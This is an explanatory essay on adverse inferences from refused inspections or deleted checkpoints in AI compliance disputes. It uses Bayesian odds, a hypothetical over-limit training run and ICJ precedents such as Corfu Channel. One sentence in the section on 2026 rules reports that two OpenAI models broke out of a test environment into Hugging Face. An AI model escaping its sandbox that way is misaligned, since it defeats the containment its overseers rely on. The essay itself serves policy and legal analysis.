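# Adverse inferences from refused access or destroyed records in AI compliance disputes

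## What an adverse inference is and which AI records it concerns

An adverse inference is a factual conclusion that a court or other decision-maker draws against a party because that party withheld or destroyed evidence under its control. The reasoning is that a party that holds a relevant document and won't show it probably expects it to hurt its case, or, as USLegal's *Adverse-Inference Rule Law and Legal Definition* puts it, withholds it "in order to conceal adverse facts".

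The problem is acute in AI because most of the evidence about whether a developer kept a rule is on the developer's own computers. In some older fields, an inspector can settle a dispute by finding the forbidden object. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding the chips therefore proves little. According to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, states have no reliable way to learn in detail what another state's computers are doing, so checking an AI agreement depends on the cooperation of the party under suspicion. They rate rules about data-centre computation as unverifiable with today's arrangements, though probably verifiable after five years of serious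 effort. Until someone makes that effort, the outcome of a dispute will depend heavily on what the developer hands over and on what a decision-maker may conclude when it hands over nothing.

### Burden, standard and presumption

The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact stays unproven. In disputes between states, it normally falls on whoever alleges the fact. Wolfrum (2007), in *Taking and Assessing Evidence in International Adjudication*, adds that while a court is still gathering evidence, both sides have a duty to cooperate and supply what they have. The burden applies only afterwards, when the court weighs the evidence and finds a gap. So a party that refuses to produce a file can't defend the refusal by saying that the other side has the burden of proof.

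The standard of proof, which is a separate matter, is how sure the decision-maker must be. Cohen (2022), in *Documentary Evidence*, identifies two main standards. Under "preponderance of evidence", usual between states, the claimant wins if its evidence outweighs the other side's. "Proof beyond reasonable doubt" belongs mainly to criminal trials, but Wolfrum sees a tendency to demand it also when an accusation against a state carries moral condemnation, as with human rights violations. It is unclear whether an accusation of running an undeclared AI training run would carry such condemnation. International courts also often do not say which standard they applied, so it is hard to tell from their judgments how much a refusal affected the outcome.

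A presumption is a rule under which a fact counts as true once a stated condition is met, usually until the other side disproves it. According to Trans-Lex, an online collection on transnational law, a presumption spares one party from producing the first proof, after which the opponent can still show the opposite. Wolfrum gives the example of a 2005 protocol on safety at sea, under which a warship that asks a ship's flag state for permission to board may, under certain conditions, treat four hours of silence as a yes. An inference is a conclusion that the decision-maker may draw by reasoning from one fact to another, but does not have to. Some lawyers call inferences "presumptions of fact", which blurs the distinction.

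### The example: an undeclared training run

An invented case helps to distinguish these ideas. Several states agree that nobody may carry out a training run above a compute limit of 10²⁵ operations without declaring it. A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing large amounts of data through the model. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

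An inspecting body suspects that a developer exceeded the limit over six weeks in one data centre and declared nothing. It asks to examine the model and the checkpoints from those six weeks. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one point in training, often with the state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters.

- In version one, the developer refuses access.
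- In version two, the checkpoints no longer exist.

Suppose the data centre holds 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over six weeks, or 1,008 hours, the chips could deliver about 10.1 million chip-hours, or roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough for the suspected run, but it doesn't show that the run happened, since the same chips could have been used in those weeks for a dozen smaller runs or for answering customers' questions.

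Who is asking matters too. Andersson Sundén and her or his co-authors' data cover 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors did the checking 95% of the time, while treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a purpose-built inspectorate for AI, partly because a violator finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. A developer that refuses access to a rival government's engineers can also blame politics, an excuse it lacks if it refuses a neutral secretariat.

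### Four responses to a refusal or a loss

The mildest response is for the decision-maker to ignore the missing evidence and consider only what other evidence exists. If that doesn't reach the standard of proof, the accusation fails. The inspecting body may still issue an unable-to-verify finding, a formal statement that it could not confirm compliance, which leaves open whether a breach occurred. This result favors the developer in version one, so a guilty developer would have good reason to refuse.

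A decision-maker can instead draw an adverse inference in the strict sense, treating the refusal or loss as some evidence of the underlying breach, here the over-limit run. Michigan Courts' *Missing Physical Evidence*, a guide for judges in that US state, sets three conditions for doing so. The party must have controlled the evidence and been able to produce it. It must have no reasonable excuse for failing to do so. The evidence must also be material, add something to what the court already has, and not be equally available to the other side. Version one easily meets the first condition. Version two meets it only if the condition is applied to the time when the checkpoints still existed, and the main issue is then whether the party had a reasonable excuse.

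Such an inference can support a case only to a limited extent. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025) describes a 2025 decision in which the English Court of Appeal rejected an attempt to use one to force findings that the trial judge did not accept on the evidence. Where the inference applies, the judge reads the evidence of the party relying on it "benevolently", but that party still needs evidence. The inspectors would therefore need evidence of their own, such as power readings or an informant's account, which the refusal could then strengthen. How much the refusal should strengthen that evidence depends on how often innocent developers also refuse access or lose records.

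The third response is to presume the breach until the developer disproves it. Michigan law reserves its adverse presumption for intentional and fraudulent conduct. In version one of the example, the developer can rebut the presumption at any time by granting access. In version two, the missing records may have been the best rebuttal evidence, so an honest developer with poor records could lose a case it would have won with good ones.

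Lastly, the rules can make the refusal or loss an offence of its own. The developer is then punished for obstructing the inspection, and nobody has to decide whether the run took place. Some sanctions go further and end the case. In one Michigan lawsuit, the plaintiff's experts took a piece of evidence apart without running a crucial test that was possible only during disassembly. The defendants could then never run the test, and the court dismissed the claim because this was unfair to them, without having to find what the test would have shown.

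A regulator might both fine a developer for refusing access and count the refusal as evidence. EU law, for example, has provisions of both kinds, though in different fields.

### Which records an AI dispute turns on

| Record | What it is | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of a model's parameters | Which model exists, how large it is and, once running, what it can do |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies from during training | That training passed through particular stages, and how far it had gone |
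| Training logs | Running records of steps, settings, errors and chips in use | When a run took place and how much compute it consumed |
| Data manifests | Lists of the datasets that went into training, with amounts | What the model learned from, and how much of it |
| Evaluation results | Scores and reports from tests of the model | What the developer knew about dangerous abilities, and when |
| Usage logs | Records of requests to the model and its replies | Whether the model was in use at a given date, by whom and for what |

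For a compute limit, the weights alone are surprisingly weak evidence. A common rule of thumb for standard models is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations on 5 trillion tokens, which is well under the limit, but 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 10 trillion tokens, which exceeds it. The weight file would be the same size in both cases, so inspectors also need the number of tokens, and they need manifests, logs or checkpoints to find it. Many checkpoints record the number of training steps, which inspectors can multiply by the number of tokens per step to get the total.

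Checkpoints also help test whether the other records are genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a computing facility that both sides trust. To re-run a stretch from the middle of training, the verifier needs the checkpoint where that stretch began.

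A developer can also use the registry to clear itself by showing that too few chip-hours remain unexplained. In the example, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 6.9 million of the 10.1 million chip-hours. If the developer can prove that 3.2 million went to other work, the remainder can't have held the forbidden run. This assumes that the run stayed in one building and within the six weeks. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. In version two, if reliable logs account for the chips, the missing checkpoints would have added little, so the case for an inference is weak.

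### What "access" to a model can mean

The most limited form of access lets inspectors send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A developer can give more access by switching off the safety filters, or by letting inspectors train the model a little more to see what abilities emerge. Deeper access lets inspectors observe the model's internal calculations as it runs, and the fullest access lets them examine the weights and code directly. Inspectors may also want documents and interviews with staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of rule.

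How deeply inspectors should examine a system depends on the rule. NTIA's *Facilitate appropriate access to AI systems for evaluation*, a US government report, cites a comment in which the evaluation group ARC argued that auditors need resources to simulate what a thief could do with a model's stolen architecture and parameters. That makes sense for a rule about dangerous abilities. For the compute limit, inspectors would learn almost nothing from questioning the model, however much questioning the developer allowed. A developer that offers the wrong access can therefore look cooperative without reducing the suspicion.

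A developer may have an honest reason to refuse the deepest access, though, because model weights are valuable and easy to copy. Harack and colleagues treat the tension between transparency and security as a central political obstacle to some AI agreements. The usual compromise is managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets while still answering the compliance question. One technical form uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart caution that a well-resourced state may be able to break that seal on existing AI chips. A developer that turns down such an arrangement in 2026 might therefore be hiding a violation, or it might be worried that its secrets would leak.

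### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. These include documentation and, for the most advanced models, measures against risks such as loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out these powers article by article. Regulators still depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained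 that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

In the United States, leading companies have made voluntary commitments, but the frontier AI bills before Congress have not become law. International limits exist only as drafts and proposals. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). A year later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their call was a political statement, and that same week AI Safety Connect was still urging governments to open negotiations on thresholds and on an authority able to verify them (*Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026).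 No court or tribunal has ruled on whether anyone crossed an international AI red line, so the precedents for judging refused access or a missing checkpoint come from older fields.

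## How much a refusal or a loss should change the odds of a breach

A refusal strengthens the case against a developer only if violators refuse more often than compliant developers do. By Bayes' rule, how much it strengthens the case depends on how often each group would refuse. Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, so the percentages that follow are illustrative.

### The odds rule

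Let B stand for the underlying breach, here the undeclared training run above the limit, and R for the refusal. There are two ways to calculate the probability that both happened. One can start with the breach and ask how often violators refuse, or start with the refusal and ask how often refusers are violators. Both must give the same answer:

P(B) × P(R | B) = P(R) × P(B | R)

The vertical bar means "given". The same goes for developers that did not commit the breach:

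P(no B) × P(R | no B) = P(R) × P(no B | R)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one gets rid of P(R), the overall share of developers that refuse, and leaves

P(B | R) / P(no B | R) = [P(B) / P(no B)] × [P(R | B) / P(R | no B)]

or, in words,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The prior odds reflect what the decision-maker knew before the refusal, and the posterior odds also take the refusal into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a refusal if there was a breach, divided by its probability if there was none. If the ratio is 1, the refusal doesn't change the odds. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 mean a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

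Not every court welcomes this kind of reasoning. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend the use of probability in two English family cases, one of which the Court of Appeal criticised in 2018. They think the laws of probability keep a judge's findings from contradicting each other, but they don't claim that a judge needs Bayes' formula or that it is enough. That seems about right for AI disputes too. A tribunal that treats a refusal as strong evidence is assuming that innocent developers seldom refuse, even if it never writes down a percentage, and someone should ask whether that assumption is true.

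### Refused access and lost checkpoints in numbers

Suppose the inspecting body puts the probability of an over-limit run at 20%, based on power readings and a chip count. Suppose also that 80% of violators would refuse to let inspectors examine the model, and that 30% of compliant developers would also refuse, mostly for fear that their weights would leak. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7, and raises the odds of a breach from 0.25 to 0.67, a probability of 40%.

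In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers in this position, 200 are violators, and 160 of them refuse. Of the 800 compliant developers, 240 refuse. A refusal therefore doubles the probability of a breach, from 20% to 40%, but most of the developers that refuse are compliant.

Now suppose the inspectors offer managed access, with limits that remove most innocent reasons for refusing, and only 5% of compliant developers still refuse. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, and the probability of a breach rises to 80%. Violators still refuse at the same rate, so the refusal is stronger evidence only because fewer compliant developers refuse.

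The same reasoning applies to lost checkpoints. If a developer's software routinely overwrites old checkpoints to save space, they will usually be gone whether or not the developer committed a breach. Suppose 95% of violators and 90% of compliant developers lose checkpoints this way. The ratio is then 1.06, and the probability of a breach rises only from 20% to 21%. Losing checkpoints after receiving a preservation notice is stronger evidence. Suppose 30% of violators would lose them at that point, against 2% of compliant developers. The ratio is then 15, and the probability rises from 20% to about 79%.

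| Event | Violators (of 200) | Compliant developers (of 800) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of full access | 160 | 240 | 2.7 | 40% |
| Refusal of managed access | 160 | 40 | 16 | 80% |
| Routine overwriting of checkpoints | 190 | 720 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Loss of checkpoints after a preservation notice | 60 | 16 | 15 | 79% |

Most violators in the last row kept their checkpoints, but losing them is still strong evidence of a breach because it almost never happens to those who complied. Overwriting is very weak evidence, even though it happens to nearly every violator, because it is about as common among those who complied.

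The results also depend heavily on the starting probability. If inspectors picked developers at random and only 1% were violators, a refusal of managed access would raise the probability of a violation to only 14%. The 80% probability is enough for a tribunal that asks only which side has the better evidence, but not for one that requires near certainty, such as 95%. To reach 95%, a refusal alone would need a likelihood ratio of 76. If 80% of violators refused, only about 1% of compliant developers could do so.

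An 80% probability of breach that rests on a refusal alone also calls for caution because the evidence is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes the probative value of evidence from its sufficiency and its degree of completeness. The likelihood ratio measures only probative value, so it doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

### Three ways to misread a refusal

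How much a refusal raises the probability of a violation depends mainly on how often compliant developers also refuse. A violator's strong motive to refuse therefore doesn't show that a developer who refused is probably a violator. If every violator refused, instead of 80%, and 30% of compliant developers still refused, the probability that a developer who refused is a violator would rise only from 40% to 45%.

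Innocent parties sometimes withhold evidence too. In *Missing Evidence*, the American evidence scholar Nance (1991) points out that people who are in the right are often unsure of winning and may hide something to prevent a wrong verdict. The evidence may also embarrass them for reasons unrelated to the case, or they may have destroyed it without thinking of it as evidence. Nance therefore argues that we can often fairly guess that a party expected the missing item to hurt its case, but that the guess that it knew it was in the wrong is much weaker. An AI developer, for example, might refuse to show its checkpoints because it fears that inspectors will mistake a dozen small runs for one large one.

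*Trying the Trial* (Pollis, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Livermore, who held that an adverse inference is "more likely to be wrong than right" unless one knows which belief lay behind the conduct. In the table, that is true for refusals of full access, where 240 of the 400 refusers are innocent, but not for refusals of managed access, where only 40 of 200 are. Like managed access, the condition in the Michigan Courts guide that a party must lack a reasonable excuse removes many of the innocent refusers from the count.

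**A single refusal should be counted only once.** Suppose the developer won't let inspectors into the data centre, and the inspectors then report that they have seen no checkpoints or training logs and interviewed no engineers. A tribunal that treated these gaps as three separate refusals would multiply the odds by 2.7 three times and arrive at 83%. The right answer is still 40%, because the refusal leads to all three gaps whether or not the developer is guilty. Given the refusal, their likelihood ratio is therefore 1.

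For any further event, the tribunal has to consider only developers that have already refused, and compare how often the event would happen among violators and among compliant developers. If the developer later deletes the logs in defiance of a preservation notice, the deletion needs its own ratio because it is a new act that few innocent refusers would commit.

Double counting can also happen when inspectors later obtain the withheld evidence. Once they can read the checkpoints, as Nance notes, they no longer need to infer from the refusal what the checkpoints contain. A tribunal that relied on both the checkpoints and what the refusal had suggested about them would be using the same information twice. The refusal could then add only the weaker conclusion that the developer knew it was in the wrong.

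A refusal may show that a developer is hiding something without showing what. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore, whom Pollis quotes, wrote that an inference from suppressed evidence works "indefinitely though strongly, against the whole mass of alleged facts" in a party's case. That makes it hard to infer one particular breach from a refusal.

Suppose that, of the same 1,000 developers, 200 made the over-limit run, another 200 broke a different rule, say by concealing safety test results, and 600 broke none. If 80% of each guilty group refuses, along with 80 of the 600, there are 400 refusers (160 + 160 + 80), the same as before. The probability that a refuser broke some rule is 80%, but the probability that it made the over-limit run is still 40%. A tribunal that assumed any refuser with something to hide was hiding the over-limit run would put the probability of that run at 80%, twice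 the correct figure.

Inspectors can reduce the problem by asking for less. A developer that is hiding bad test results has good reason to refuse a general examination of its model, but much less reason to refuse a request for only six weeks of chip-usage records. Refusing the narrower request is therefore stronger evidence of the run.

### Truth-seeking and punishment

All of these calculations assume that a decision-maker draws the inference because it is probably true. Courts have also drawn it to punish the party that hid or destroyed evidence, or to deter others from doing the same, which can lead to different results. According to Nance's *Missing Evidence*, an inference makes up for lost proof when it approximates what the missing item would have shown, and becomes a penalty when it goes further. Some courts, as early as 1722 in England, have gone further by requiring the fact-finder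 to assume the worst about what was missing. A tribunal that did so whenever a developer refused full access would find a breach in 400 of the 1,000 cases, and 240 of those findings would be wrong.

Even so, deterrence is a serious argument for the penalty, because an inference that only replaces the lost evidence is too weak to deter deletion when deletion may go unnoticed. Suppose a developer faces a fine of $100 million if its checkpoints prove the run, and inspectors have a one-in-four chance of noticing if it deletes them. If the tribunal responds to a detected deletion only by assuming that the checkpoints would have proved the run, deletion cuts the expected fine to $25 million. The penalty for developers who are caught would have to exceed $400 million to make deletion worse for them than keeping the checkpoints.

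Sanchirico's *Evidence Tampering* (2004) supplies the theory behind this. It treats a trial as one part of a larger system by which the law influences everyday behaviour, whereas the usual view is that a trial exists to find out what happened. Pollis summarises Sanchirico's example of a manufacturer that cuts corners and destroys the evidence. Once destroying evidence becomes less worthwhile, the firm looks for other ways to avoid losing in court, such as designing a safe product. The AI equivalent would be a developer that stays under the compute limit because it can no longer count on deleting the proof. The theory's weak point is empirical. Swift, another scholar in the debate, objected that nobody knows how much rules of evidence affect conduct outside the courtroom.

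For at least two centuries, English and American courts have responded to evidence tampering by letting the opponent ask jurors to hold it against the offender. Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, argues that courts should "radically" curtail this practice. Jurors can only guess what the lost item would have contained. They may also conclude that a party that hides evidence is the kind of party that does wrong, which is a judgment of character. Nance's main objection, however, is that policing how parties preserve and select evidence is a judge's work. Judges can order the offender to pay money, or use issue preclusion, which means treating a disputed point as settled against the offender. Nance (2011), in the companion essay *Evidentiary Foul Play*, adds dismissing the case or giving judgment by default.

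Pollis replies that jurors weigh circumstantial evidence all the time, and that suppressed evidence is no harder to weigh than the rest. He answers the worry about character by arguing that jurors are more likely to draw the obvious conclusion, that the party hid the item because it was harmful. He also doubts that judges will police suppression, since they have had the tools for years and have been reluctant to use them. On guesswork, he expects unexplained destruction to matter mainly in close cases, where it ought to matter. The odds rule supports him on this point, since a likelihood ratio of 15 raises a probability of 2% only to 23% but raises 45% to 92%.

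Much of this dispute is about juries, and an AI treaty body or a regulator wouldn't have one. The same people would probably judge both the facts and the developer's conduct during the inspection. Nance's objection about how to divide the work between judge and jury would no longer apply, but his concern about mixing the two tasks would be more pressing, because nobody outside the panel could tell how much of a finding was inference and how much was annoyance with the developer. Issue preclusion also looks riskier between states than in a private lawsuit. Nance observed in 1991 that third parties read a judgment as a statement about the disputed facts. If a panel declared the over-limit run proven to punish a refusal, other governments might respond as if the run had taken place.

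His earlier essay sets out more cautious priorities. A court should first try to get the evidence produced, then compensate the other side for what it has lost, and punish only where these don't deter enough. It should also avoid using inferences to punish if a fine would do, because a fine doesn't distort the finding of fact. He does concede that inferences have an advantage, because a court can draw one without formally declaring that anybody suppressed evidence. That could matter a good deal to a panel that has to keep working with the state it suspects.

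### When the loss was merely negligent

The two justifications differ most clearly in cases of carelessness. *My Dog Ate My Email* (Makara, 2009) describes how American federal courts were long divided over such cases. Some courts required bad faith or intent before telling jurors that they could hold missing evidence against a party, while others required only negligence. For electronic records, a federal rule has required an intent to deprive the other side of the information since December 2015. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) examines this test.

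If the point of the inference is truth, a negligent loss should count for little or nothing. Go back to the checkpoints that disappeared after a preservation notice, which 60 violators and 16 compliant developers lost. Suppose all 16 compliant developers were simply careless. If violators are careless at the same rate of 2%, then four of the 60 lost their checkpoints by accident and 56 deleted them on purpose. Now suppose an investigation establishes that a particular loss was an accident. The comparison is then between four violators and 16 compliant developers, and the probability of a breach is back at 20%, where it started. The whole jump to 79% came from the suspicion of intent. (A firm that is careless with its records may be careless about compute limits too. If 3% of violators had such accidents, against 2% of compliant developers, the probability would be 27%.)

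The punitive justification gives a less settled answer. If the aim is to deter deceit, an accidental loss involves none, and Nance thinks courts should hesitate before imposing sanctions that imply it. If the aim is to make developers look after their records, some penalty for negligence makes sense. But it doesn't follow that the penalty should be a finding of breach, which would be wrong for 16 of the 20 developers whose loss was accidental. Pollis reports that Nance was still willing in 2010 to extend issue preclusion to all cases of bad faith and, quite plausibly, to many of gross negligence. This is consistent because Nance treats preclusion as a sanction, not a conclusion about what happened, but a developer that never made the run would still be held in breach.

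Nobody knows which side the lost checkpoints would have helped. They might have proved the run or ruled it out, and before anyone had opened them, these possibilities averaged out to the same 20%. Raising the odds of a breach would therefore give the inspectors more than the checkpoints were worth to them in advance. But the inspectors did nothing wrong, and without their best evidence they can no longer settle the question cheaply, which money can make up for. After the 1979 air disaster near Chicago, a court made an airline that had destroyed an internal report pay the extra costs the plaintiff incurred in proving liability without it. A careless AI developer could likewise pay for reconstructing the six weeks from power records and chip registries.

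## The International Court of Justice on withheld evidence, from Corfu Channel to Myanmar

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague that settles disputes between states, faced withheld evidence in its first case. None of its judgments on withheld evidence concerns AI, but they are an obvious source of guidance for an AI treaty. Only states can appear before the Court, so in the example of the undeclared training run, the accused would be the state that hosts the data centre. The dispute would be about what that state knew, allowed or failed to hand over.

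### What the Court can demand

Article 49 of the Court's Statute lets the judges ask either side for any document or explanation, even before the hearings begin. If a state refuses, the Court takes "formal note" of the refusal, but the Statute attaches no consequence to the note. The Court can't search a ministry, fine a government or jail an official, so a state willing to accept the note can keep its documents. The judges decide whether to hold the refusal against it.

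The Court can also appoint its own experts under Article 50. If a state does not appear, Article 53 requires the Court to satisfy itself that the claim is well founded in fact and law before ruling against the absent party. The Court therefore cannot enter an automatic default judgment, one of the sanctions Nance proposed for American courts.

### What the Court inferred about Albania

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north through the strait between the Greek island of Corfu and the Albanian coast. Two of them, the destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel. Britain claimed £875,000 in damages. The outcome of the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) depended on what Albania had known about the minefield.

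Albania said that it had no navy and had laid no mines. Britain never quite dropped the accusation that Albania had laid them itself, but the Court set it aside because Britain offered no evidence. Britain put more work into showing that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer named Karel Kovacic, said he had seen the ships loading mines in the port of Sibenik a few days before the explosions. The Court sent experts to Sibenik and still found the proof inadequate. It reasoned that even if Kovacic was telling the truth, he had not shown that the ships laid these mines off Albania, and that so grave a charge against a state needed more certainty. The Court also refused to infer a joint plot from the treaty of friendship between Albania and Yugoslavia.

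Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court refused to presume this from Albania's control of its own waters. A state doesn't necessarily know about every unlawful act on its territory, and control alone doesn't shift the burden of proof. But the Court held that control has two consequences. First, a state must explain such an act when another state asks it to. It can't simply reply that it knows nothing, and up to a point it must say what it did to find out. Second, because the victim often can't get direct evidence from inside another country, the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" and to circumstantial evidence. The required degree of certainty remains just as high, so the inferences must "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

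The Court then considered Albania's conduct. Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, when it fired in the direction of two British cruisers and insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. An Albanian officer testified that the lookout posts had orders to report every movement to him. After the minesweeping in November, when Albania certainly knew about the mines, it sent the United Nations a furious telegram about the British ships but didn't mention the minefield. A second telegram two weeks later also contained no protest against the minelaying, although laying mines without Albania's consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania never opened an inquiry.

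The Court also asked whether anyone could have laid the mines unseen. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area. The experts went to Albania to test whether a lookout would have noticed them. On a moonless night in January 1949, a small motor ship with its lights out sailed past the monastery where Albania said it had kept a lookout. Observers there saw the ship, and heard its engine from 1,800 metres away. The experts concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed the minelaying, and the Court held that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

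The Court inferred Albania's knowledge from what Albania had said and done, and from what a person standing on that coast could see and hear. This was not an adverse inference in the strict sense, because the Court didn't reason that Albania was hiding a document that would have proved its knowledge. Albania's silence about the minefield comes closest to supporting such an inference. A government surprised to find foreign mines in its waters would very probably complain, so Albania's failure to complain is much easier to explain if it already knew.

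The Court also noted that the two groups of facts supported each other. It put no numbers on them, but the odds rule shows why this matters. If two independent pieces of evidence are each nine times as likely when the state knew as when it didn't, their combined likelihood ratio is 81. Hardly any single piece of evidence is that strong, and a ratio of 81 would raise a probability from 20% to 95%.

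On this approach, a state wouldn't be responsible for an over-limit training run merely because it took place in a data centre on the state's territory. But the state would have to answer questions about the data centre, and saying it didn't know what the company was doing wouldn't be enough. Other states could base their case on electricity use, chip deliveries and how the state behaved once the suspicion became public.

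### Britain's secret orders

Accounts of Corfu Channel often leave out that Britain withheld evidence. Albania complained that the British squadron had violated its sovereignty. Warships may sail through such a strait in peacetime if their passage is "innocent", meaning that it doesn't threaten the coastal state, but Albania maintained that the squadron's passage was a show of force combined with spying. It could point to a British naval telegram, sent four days after the explosions, which reported that the ships had made the most of their chance to study Albania's coastal defences. The telegram referred to a set of orders code-named XCU.

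The Court asked Britain for the XCU orders under Article 49. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses wouldn't answer questions about them. The judges acknowledged that they therefore couldn't know what the orders contained. Even so, they declined to draw from the refusal any conclusion that differed from what the actual events suggested. Britain's representative had told them that the orders dealt only with what to do if someone fired on the ships. The commander of the *Volage* had testified that they listed positions from which this might happen, but the Court didn't think that this amounted to an instruction to spy. It also gave weight to the fact that the squadron had not responded with force even after two ships hit mines. By 14 votes to two, it found that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty. (It unanimously condemned the minesweeping in November, which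 Britain had carried out against Albania's clearly expressed wish.)

The XCU orders later became available in the British archives. The international lawyer Anthony Carty argued in 2004 that they would have damaged Britain's case that the passage was innocent. If he is right, Britain's refusal to produce them was informative, and the Court put Albania at a disadvantage by treating the refusal as no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

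The Court inferred Albania's state of mind partly from its silence, but in the same judgment it inferred nothing about Britain's from its refusal to produce naval orders. The difference is awkward but partly defensible. Navies keep their orders secret whether or not the orders are damaging, so a refusal to produce them is only weak evidence, whereas an innocent government has little reason to keep quiet about somebody else's minefield. The Court also had a good deal of direct evidence about how the ships had behaved. But their behaviour was weaker evidence of why the Admiralty had sent them, which the orders would have addressed. The judges also relied on the British representative's description of documents that Britain wouldn't let them check. A tribunal that accepts a developer's summary of its own missing logs would likewise be relying on an account it can't check.

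### The Supreme Defence Council minutes

Almost sixty years later, secrecy was again the reason for withholding evidence, this time in a genocide case. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued, arguing that Serbia was responsible for atrocities that Bosnian Serb forces had committed during the war of 1992 to 1995. Much depended on how far the government in Belgrade had directed those forces. The minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, through which the presidents of Yugoslavia, Serbia and Montenegro commanded the Yugoslav army, were an obvious source of evidence. Belgrade had given the minutes to the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried individuals, but the tribunal had agreed to keep sensitive passages confidential. Bosnia had only a version with those passages blacked out.

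In December 2005, Bosnia asked the Court to call for the full minutes under Article 49. The Court declined, and kept to that decision when Bosnia raised the matter again. Serbia said that its government had classified the passages as military secrets and that releasing them would harm national security. Bosnia argued that Serbia's refusal should reverse the burden of proof, or at least leave the Court free to draw its own conclusions.

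The Court gave its reasons in paragraphs 204 to 206 of its 2007 judgment. After restating the ordinary rule on the burden of proof, it noted that Bosnia had extensive evidence from elsewhere, especially the criminal tribunal's accessible records, and had made ample use of it. A British general, Richard Dannatt, had drawn on some of those records when he testified for Bosnia about Belgrade's relations with the Bosnian Serbs. On the inference, the Court said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion. It didn't say whether it had followed the suggestion, and its later findings show no sign that it did.

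Because the Court had never asked Serbia for the minutes, there was no refusal for it to take formal note of. This is a serious weakness in the Court's approach. A request was the only tool the judges had, and they decided not to use it. They then faced a gap in the evidence that a request might have closed or at least made easier to interpret.

The judges' reason for not needing the minutes is also unconvincing. Bosnia had thousands of other documents, but that doesn't mean any of them contained the same information as the blacked-out passages. Judges who haven't seen a document can only guess whether it would add anything, and here they guessed in favour of the party that was withholding it.

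Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh objected to this in a dissent. He thought it reasonable to expect that the full minutes would have shed light on the two central questions, whether there had been intent to destroy a group and whether Serbia was responsible for what the Bosnian Serbs did. In his view, the Court should have asked for the minutes, and a refusal should then have shifted the burden of proof or at least allowed the liberal inferences of Corfu Channel. If the burden had shifted, Serbia would have had to prove that it did not control the killers. Liberal inferences would have been a much weaker remedy, because Bosnia would still have needed a convincing case, though the blacked-out passages could have formed part of it.

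The standard of proof made Bosnia's task harder still. Citing Corfu Channel, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, where they killed more than 7,000 men and boys. It also accepted that Belgrade had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army. But Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade controlled the operation at Srebrenica, or that it knew about the plan when it supplied the help. The Court held by 13 votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide. It also found that Serbia had failed in its duties to prevent the genocide and to punish those responsible.

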